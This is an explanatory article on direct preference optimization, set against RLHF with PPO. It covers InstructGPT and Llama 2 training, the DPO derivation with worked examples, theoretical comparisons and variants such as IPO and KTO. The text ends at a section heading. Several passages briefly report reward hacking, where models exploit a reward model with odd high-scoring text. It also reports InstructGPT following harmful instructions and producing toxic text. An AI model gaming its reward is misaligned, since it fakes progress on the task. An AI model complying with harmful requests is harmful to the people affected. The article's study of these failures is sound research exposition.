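# Direct preference optimization and open tools: how preference training became cheap, and what that shows about the spread of safety methods

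## What did preference training require before DPO?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It is part of post-training, the training that turns a model which only predicts text into an assistant. Before DPO, learning from such judgements usually meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF needs several models running together and a great deal of paid human labour, and few organisations besides the large AI laboratories attempted it. DPO uses a single loss function and a fixed file of comparisons. Together with free software and public datasets, it let small teams do the same kind of training.

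RLHF started out partly as a safety technique, so DPO is a useful case for studying when safety methods spread from one developer to another. Preference training became cheap, but the developers who adopted it may or may not have used it for safety training.

### Predicting text and imitating answers

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This is usually written π(y | x), the probability that a model π gives to an answer y after a prompt x. Preference training mostly consists of raising this probability for some answers and lowering it for others.

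A model trained only on web pages is good at continuing text, which is not the same as doing what somebody asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, the OpenAI model they started from. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. On a page of writing exercises that would be a perfectly likely continuation. After OpenAI's post-training, the model wrote the frog story. (The researchers picked the prompt to make the point.)

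The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on these as it trained on web pages, by learning to predict each next token. This helps a lot, but only up to a point. While building the assistant Llama 2-Chat, Meta's researchers collected 27,540 such examples, compared 180 of them with the fine-tuned model's own answers, and found that the model's were often about as good. In *Llama 2* (2023), they argue that a model trained by imitation learns from the annotators' poor answers as well as their good ones, and cannot write better than the best annotators.

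Judging an answer is easier than writing one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different model, and asks which is better. Most people can answer that without being able to write a good goldfish poem themselves. Meta's researchers similarly point out that people who can't paint can still criticise a painting. So by comparing answers, annotators can provide information about ones that are better than anything they would have written.

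A preference pair records one such comparison. It consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Preference training is any training on such pairs. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, so it may still be poor. People also don't always agree on which answer is better. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

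### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues called their models InstructGPT. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) treats their procedure as the canonical recipe of 2022 and 2023. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, supplied the human judgement.

The first stage was SFT, on about 13,000 prompts. In the second, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs, since ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model on these pairs. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x.

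The contractors never gave the scores that the reward model learned from their rankings. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical tool for turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

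where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores split the vote evenly. A lead of one point means that 73% of judgements go to the better answer, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

Training the reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices look likely. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

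$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose choices were not used in training, the models predicted 69.6% of the choices correctly, a little below the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

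In the third stage no person judges anything. The language model writes answers to a further 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is a catch, though, and it shows in the objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

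The first term is the average score of the answers that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, writes. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become than under the reference model. Beta (β) scales the penalty. InstructGPT set it to 0.02, a fairly loose constraint that subtracted about a tenth of a point for an answer that had become 150 times more likely.

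The penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it has seen. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into odd text that scores highly but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied, where maximizing the score alone would collapse them onto a few high-scoring ones. The penalty doesn't solve the problem entirely. In *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert put the accuracy of the reward models then in use at 65 to 75%, and argued that a model trained for too long against one ends up overdoing whatever it scores highly.

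The results made the recipe famous. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. The third stage for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. This was a small added expense for a company that had already paid for GPT-3. For everyone else, making the procedure work was a bigger difficulty than the amount of computation.

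### Four models at once

The algorithm that OpenAI used for the third stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In its common form it keeps four models at work together:

- The policy is the language model in training. It writes the answers, and it is the only one of the four that anybody wants to keep at the end.
- The reward model, now frozen, scores each finished answer.
- The reference model, also frozen, supplies the probabilities for the divergence penalty.
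- The value model (or critic) predicts, token by token, how much reward is still to come. It trains alongside the policy.

A score of 1.5 for a 300-token answer doesn't show which tokens contributed to it, or whether 1.5 is good for that prompt. PPO therefore compares the reward with the value model's prediction, then raises the probability of tokens that did better than predicted and lowers the rest. It also limits the benefit one update can get from changing a token's probability. In InstructGPT, that benefit stopped growing once the probability had changed by 20% in either direction. The value model has to be roughly right for this to work. *Baichuan 2* (2023), on a family of Chinese open models trained with the same four-model set-up, describes starting the value model's training 20 steps early. Training can be done without a value model, but the experiments in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024)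 were less stable that way.

For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and reference models had 175 billion parameters each and the reward and value models had 6 billion each, about 362 billion in all. OpenAI kept the reward model small partly because larger ones trained less stably. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO takes more than three times the memory of SFT, even at modest model sizes.

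PPO also has to generate fresh answers throughout training. Its objective depends on the answers the policy writes now, and these change with every update, so old answers soon become unrepresentative. Picking a token is also a discrete choice, and ordinary gradient methods cannot pass a score back through it, so PPO has to write answers, score them and adjust the policy. Writing is slow because the model produces one token at a time. In a run by Santacroce and colleagues at Microsoft, with a model of 7 billion parameters, each sample took 18.75 seconds, of which 17.23 were spent running the models and 1.52 updating them. Meta needed about 330 seconds for each PPO iteration on its model of 70 billion parameters, so a successful run of 200 to 400 iterations took roughly 18 to 37 hours.

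Zheng, Dou and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance wrote in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) that RLHF training often failed repeatedly, and that the cost of trial and error kept researchers from attempting it at all. They blame the single reward at the end of a long answer and the enormous space of possible texts, which make training sensitive to settings that nobody can choose in advance. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) identifies another cause, large swings in the average and range of the reward scores during a run. The reward is also a misleading measure of whether a run is going well. Zheng and colleagues found that the length of the answers and their divergence from the SFT model were more informative than the reward and the loss.

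A run could also finish and leave the model worse. Santacroce and colleagues trained on questions from the Stack Exchange forums and saw models learn to repeat themselves. With GPT-4 as judge, their ordinary PPO model did slightly worse than the SFT model it had started from. Across four datasets, PPO gained only about two percentage points on average, although their modified version gained about seven.

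InstructGPT's training also made it worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline by mixing text from GPT-3's original training data into the PPO updates. This fix requires the model's original training data, which teams that have only downloaded a model usually don't have.

### The labelling behind Llama 2-Chat

Meta published Llama 2 two months after the DPO paper, and its chat version shows how much preference data a well-funded developer collected for the older approach. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked how much better it was. They produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 and the last with 249,356. Anthropic's public dataset, one of the best known at the time, was less than an eighth of that size.

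Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches because, as the model improved, its answers stopped resembling those the reward model had learned from, and the reward model's accuracy could fall. Through five successive versions, Meta kept collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers, retraining the reward models and training the chat model again. Up to the fourth version, the researchers used only a simpler method called rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to a prompt and then trains on the one with the highest score. After that, they added PPO on top of it. Labelling got harder over time because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers of similar quality.

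The best-known figure for what this cost is an outsider's estimate. In Interconnects, Lambert first put the preference data at about $25 million at market rates, then within days cut this to about $8 million to account for conversations that run to about four turns each. The lower figure works out to between five and six dollars a comparison. Lambert estimated the cost of the whole project at $20 million to $45 million. Even if these rough numbers are off by a factor of two, the project was too expensive for any university group to repeat. In the textbook, Lambert calls a contract of around $500,000 small, and warns that a team without a working training pipeline may waste much of the data it buys.

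### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The people who developed RLHF for language models did so partly to advance alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. InstructGPT came from OpenAI's alignment team, and Ouyang and colleagues present it as part of a programme meant to carry over to far more capable systems. They also noted that developers might not adopt a method with a high "alignment tax", meaning one that makes a model much worse at other things, and they counted RLHF's low tax as good news. Christiano (2023), who worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, still defended that work on alignment grounds in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, but rejected the idea that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

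The caution was sensible, because the objective above has no term for safety and trains a model towards whatever the labellers prefer. OpenAI asked its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation. The resulting models mostly followed instructions, even harmful ones. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

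Meta collected its safety data separately. Annotators tried to provoke bad answers and compared the results under safety-specific guidelines, and Meta discarded any pair in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the rejected one safe. In 35% of the remaining safety pairs, both answers were unsafe, so those pairs showed only which answer was less bad. Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. During PPO, it used the safety score if annotators had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

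## How does DPO do without a reward model and reinforcement learning?

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, which rewards a model for answers people prefer and penalizes it for moving away from the reference model. A known formula gives the best policy for this objective, and it can be rearranged to give the reward for which any given policy would be best. A team can therefore take the loss that trains a reward model, replace the scores with the language model's own probabilities, and train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

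In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" models had gone through only SFT.

### The best policy has a formula

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that every possible answer already has a reward r(x, y). For that prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

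Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy achieves it:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right]$$

The next step folds the reward into the reference model. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), so that answers with high rewards gain on the others. The results no longer add up to one, so divide them all by their total, Z(x). This gives a new policy:

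$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In terms of this policy, the thing to minimise is simply

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\big] - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the rewards and the reference model, but not on π, so the best policy is the one that minimizes the divergence. The divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*.

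For example, suppose the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The multipliers are then 1, 2.72 and 7.39. If we multiply each probability by its multiplier and divide by the total, about 2.79, we get the best policy's probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. With β at 0.1, the penalty is much weaker, and the answer with the highest reward gets a probability of more than 99.9%.

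In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues credited the formula to earlier work on reinforcement learning. It was hard to use for language models because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens, and even a rough estimate of the sum takes a lot of compute.

### Running the formula backwards

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

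$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the best policy makes it, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The impossible sum is still there. However, preference training never needs the reward of a single answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

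$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right)$$

The subtraction would not work for answers to two different prompts, since each prompt has its own Z(x).

Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

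$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the score r. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". They also prove that the substitution doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. A similar derivation works for rankings of more than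 two answers.

DPO treats preference training as a classification problem, in which the task is to predict which of two answers the annotator chose. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected answers under both the trained model and the reference model. The code in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix computes the loss in five lines.

Most of PPO's machinery is then unnecessary. DPO's loss is an average over a fixed dataset of answer pairs, so the model doesn't generate answers during training. The program only computes the probability the model assigns to each answer, and ordinary gradient methods work throughout. DPO compares each answer with the other one in its pair, so it doesn't need the value model that PPO uses for comparison. Besides the model being trained, DPO needs only the frozen reference model, and a team can compute that model's log-probabilities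 for the whole dataset before training.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model. Writing $\hat{r}$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

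Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the part in the last brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong ordering under the current implicit rewards. The weight is near 0 for pairs that these rewards already rank correctly by a wide margin, so those pairs hardly affect the model, and near 1 for pairs ranked wrongly by a wide margin.

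Rafailov and colleagues also tested a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without that weight. On summaries of Reddit posts, it produced a model that repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the unlimited push against rejected answers. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training can always improve its score by lowering it further, even after the model has stopped producing sensible text. In DPO, the push weakens as the model learns to tell the two answers apart.

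*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), a theoretical paper without experiments, argues that the loss lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones, even though the same weight applies to both. The loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls by a larger factor.

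### One preference pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −48, and β is 0.1. Log-probabilities of this size are normal for whole answers, since fifty tokens with a probability of 37% each come to about −50. The table shows this pair at some possible stages of training. The margin is the gain in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus the gain in the rejected answer's.

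| Stage | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Margin × β | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| After some training | −48 | −52 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| After a very small change | −49.5 | −48.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Both answers less likely | −53 | −58 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

At the start of training, the trained model is an exact copy of the reference model. Both implicit rewards are therefore zero, which gives each answer a 50% chance of being the preferred one and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. This is true even though the reference model is about seven times more likely to produce the rejected answer than the chosen one.

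After some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 4. The chosen answer is therefore about 7 times more likely than it was, and the rejected one about 55 times less likely. The margin is 2 − (−4) = 6, and multiplying by β gives 0.6. Since σ(0.6) is about 0.65, the implicit rewards now give a 65% probability to the choice the annotator made. The loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.44. The weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35, so this pair influences the update about 30% less. If the model had moved as far in the wrong direction, the margin would be −6, the loss 1.04 and the weight 0.65.

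In the row with a very small change, the loss is already below 0.69, although the rejected answer is still almost three times as likely as the chosen one. The last row has the lowest loss, even though the chosen answer is about 20 times less likely than at the start.

If 73% of people would prefer the chosen answer, its reward is one point higher than the rejected answer's, and the best policy has a margin of 1/β, which is 10 here. At that margin, the pull from the 73% of judgements that favour the chosen answer balances the pull from the 27% that favour the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model because the balance comes at a smaller margin, such as 2 when β is 0.5.

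### When DPO and RLHF give the same result

Lambert describes DPO as using gradient ascent to solve the same constrained objective as RLHF, which is a fair description of the mathematics. But the proof that both methods produce the same policy relies on several assumptions, some of which are much more likely to hold than others.

DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which treats people's choices between answers as if they came from a hidden score for each answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists ways in which people depart from this model. They can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and annotators with different tastes don't share a single hidden score. RLHF's reward model makes the same assumption, so these problems aren't a reason to favour RLHF. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes RLHF as resting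 on two approximations: that scores can stand in for pairwise choices, and that a reward model trained on those scores will still be right about the new answers the policy writes. DPO avoids the second approximation but still makes the first.

The assumption about data is harder to satisfy. The margin settles at 10 only if the dataset contains judgements on both sides, or enough similar pairs to have the same effect. If a pair appears once, with a single label, no opposing judgement limits the margin, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows. DPO has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference model that would stop this. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces the limit on divergence only at the optimal solution, not during the training that leads there.

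The loss also doesn't directly control answers that appear in no pair. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* with a prompt that has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third zero. The dataset has one pair, in which answer 1 was preferred to answer 2. A policy that gives 10% to answer 1, zero to answer 2 and 90% to answer 3 achieves the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss only compares answers 1 and 2. RLHF could not produce this policy, because its formula for the best policy multiplies by each answer's reference probability, which is zero for answer 3. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but not the reverse.

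The example is a bit artificial because it needs a reference probability of exactly zero, which Rafailov and colleagues' theorem rules out and language models don't normally assign. But a milder version of the problem appeared in a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, where DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that answer was missing from the data. PPO kept such answers unlikely because its penalty applies to whatever the model generates.

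Ideally, the reference model is the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. Teams using someone else's pairs often don't have that model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen answers to bring the reference model closer to the one that wrote the data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a further difficulty in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, which is that the best policy can still favour the rejected answer if the reference model favours it strongly enough. The best policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers equals the reference model's gap plus the difference in reward divided by β. In the worked example, the reference model's gap is −2 and a one-point lead in reward adds 10, so the best policy favours the chosen answer by 8. If the reference model's gap had been −15, the best policy would favour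 the rejected answer by 5. Gaps that large may not be rare, since log-probabilities add up over an answer's tokens and a longer answer usually has a lower total.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only when the reference model is good enough to avoid such cases. This seems too strong. The derivation above works whichever answer is more likely under the best policy, and they acknowledge that RLHF also produces a policy that gives the rejected answer the higher probability in these cases. Their finding is better understood as a weakness of the shared objective. Because that objective measures improvement over the reference model, neither method guarantees that the answer people prefer will end up more likely than the rejected one.

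The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution π* over answers, which is the assumption most clearly false in practice. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and answers, so raising one answer's probability changes others as well. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO lower the average reward even with unlimited, error-free data. Its example has three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If most of the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the parameter to favor the first answer over the third. The best answer then loses probability, and the average reward falls below its level before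 training. RLHF on the true reward would have lowered the parameter instead. DPO's result can therefore depend on how often each comparison appears in the dataset.

Even when models are limited, DPO can do as well as RLHF or better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy, the two methods do equally well. If only the policy falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model falls short, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. This could realistically happen when the reward model is far smaller than the policy, as it was for the largest InstructGPT model. If both fall short, either method can do better.

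Shi and colleagues also constructed a task in which, when data is limited, RLHF needs far fewer pairs than DPO. The true reward depends on only k of an answer's d features. With n pairs, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. If 10 of 10,000 features are relevant, these two quantities differ roughly a hundredfold, ignoring constants. They designed the task to separate the methods, so we can infer little about ordinary datasets from the size of the gap.

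Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, 2025) prove another version of the equivalence, for reward models and policies that can express the same set of reward functions. They point out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, which makes it puzzling that methods with a reward model and online training did better in many later comparisons.

### The experiments of 2023

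Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. They used batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of one millionth for all three, and set β to 0.1 except for the summaries, where it was 0.5. They did little tuning, so the results may understate what DPO could do.

The most controlled test used film reviews. GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, had to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier replaced human judges, so the true reward was known. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and compared every pair from the same opening, which gave 150,000 pairs. They then trained 22 models with various methods and settings, and plotted each model's reward against its divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with versions of PPO that could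 use the classifier's true scores. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective, this suggests that PPO optimised it poorly, at least in these implementations.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using preference data that OpenAI had collected from people for an earlier project. The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each summary against one that a person had written. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens). DPO was also less sensitive to temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of GPT-J without fine-tuning.

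The researchers also had the two models summarize news articles, a kind of text that neither had seen in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO won 26%. Both did much worse than on Reddit posts, where DPO had also led.

Because GPT-4 might be a poor judge, Rafailov and colleagues also asked 25 volunteers, all students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, to compare summaries. In 272 judgements, people preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. The lead is modest and the sample small, with a margin of error of about six percentage points even if every judgement counts as independent. GPT-4's choices also depended on the wording of the question. It chose DPO 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the question also specified leaving out unimportant details. The researchers used the second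 wording for their main results because it came closer to the human judgements. People agreed with one another on only 65% of these pairs, so GPT-4's 67% agreement with them under that wording was about as high as anyone could expect.

The third task used a public dataset of 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. No suitable SFT model existed, so the researchers made one by training Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the chosen answers. They then applied DPO and had GPT-4 compare the results with the chosen answers in the test data. Among the methods that needed a reasonable amount of computing, only DPO improved on those answers. It did about as well as generating 128 answers to every prompt and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method far too slow for everyday use.

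The dialogue experiment is the weakest of the three comparisons with PPO. Instead of training their own PPO model for dialogue, the researchers used a public one that others had trained on the same data, and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They therefore treated the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute for what PPO might achieve. The results show that DPO worked on a real preference dataset, but not that it worked better than a well-run PPO.

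GPT-4 also made some odd decisions as a judge. When a user asked what 7 plus 2 is, the DPO model correctly said nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The chosen answer in Anthropic's data was 11, and GPT-4 called it accurate. In another example, a user asked for the home address of J.B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune. The DPO model refused on privacy grounds, and GPT-4 preferred this to the answer in the dataset. Some of the caution in Anthropic's data may have carried over to the model, but one example isn't enough to tell. The researchers asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful and did not measure harmlessness separately, although the dataset was meant to teach both.

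These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger ones to future work. They also noticed that performance on the dialogues dipped slightly late in training, and wondered whether DPO might have its own form of reward hacking. They published the paper at the NeurIPS conference that year, but the method didn't become popular immediately. According to Lambert, people didn't find data and settings that worked well, including surprisingly low learning rates, until about the autumn of 2023.

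## Where does DPO fall short, and what do its variants repair?

As DPO became popular, researchers proposed more than twenty variants, most of which change one part of the loss to remove one weakness. Several make training easier for a small team, for example by removing the need to collect paired answers, run a separate SFT stage or keep a reference model in memory. No variant has reliably beaten well-tuned DPO on the same data. PPO did beat DPO in the main 2024 comparisons, by a wide margin on programming problems but by less than a point on average across a broad set of tests. On those broader tests, the choice of preference data mattered much more than the choice of method.

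### Preferences that are nearly unanimous

DPO sets no limit on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers when all the judgements of a pair agree, as they must in the many datasets that record only one judgement per pair. Nearly unanimous preferences also lead to a large margin. With β at 0.1, it settles at 46 if 99% of people prefer the chosen answer, compared with 10 if 73% do.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a repair proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% preference means an infinite gap in reward, and no finite penalty can keep a model near its reference model against that. IPO instead maximises the probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective as

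$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where μ is a fixed model that writes the competing answers. For a dataset of pairs, this leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

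Here m is the same margin as in the worked example for DPO. With β at 0.1, the target is 5. The loss on a pair is 25 at the start of training, zero when the margin reaches 5, and 1 when it reaches 6, so training reduces a margin that exceeds the target. The margin ends at 5 for a pair on which people all agree, and at 2.3 for one on which they split 73 to 27.

IPO's derivation doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out. But IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that this doesn't keep either probability close to its starting value, so both answers can still become less likely.

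### Single answers instead of pairs

Pairs can be awkward to collect. A company with a chatbot may have thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, each about a single answer to a prompt that nobody else typed. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can use these. Its name comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that losses weigh more. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes KTO as maximising the usefulness of answers to people, as this theory measures it, instead of the likelihood of their recorded choices. The loss is

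$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1 - h(x,y))\big], \qquad h(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma(\hat{r}(x,y) - z_0) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \sigma(z_0 - \hat{r}(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

The implicit reward $\hat{r}$ is the same as in DPO. The weight w(y) lets a team count bad answers more heavily than good ones, or the reverse. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the average implicit reward of the model's own answers, which equals β times the model's divergence from the reference model.

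DPO subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, which cancels Z(x), a sum that is impractical to compute. KTO has no second answer to subtract, so it compares each answer's reward with an average over many prompts. That average can only roughly correct for differences between prompts.

### One training stage instead of two

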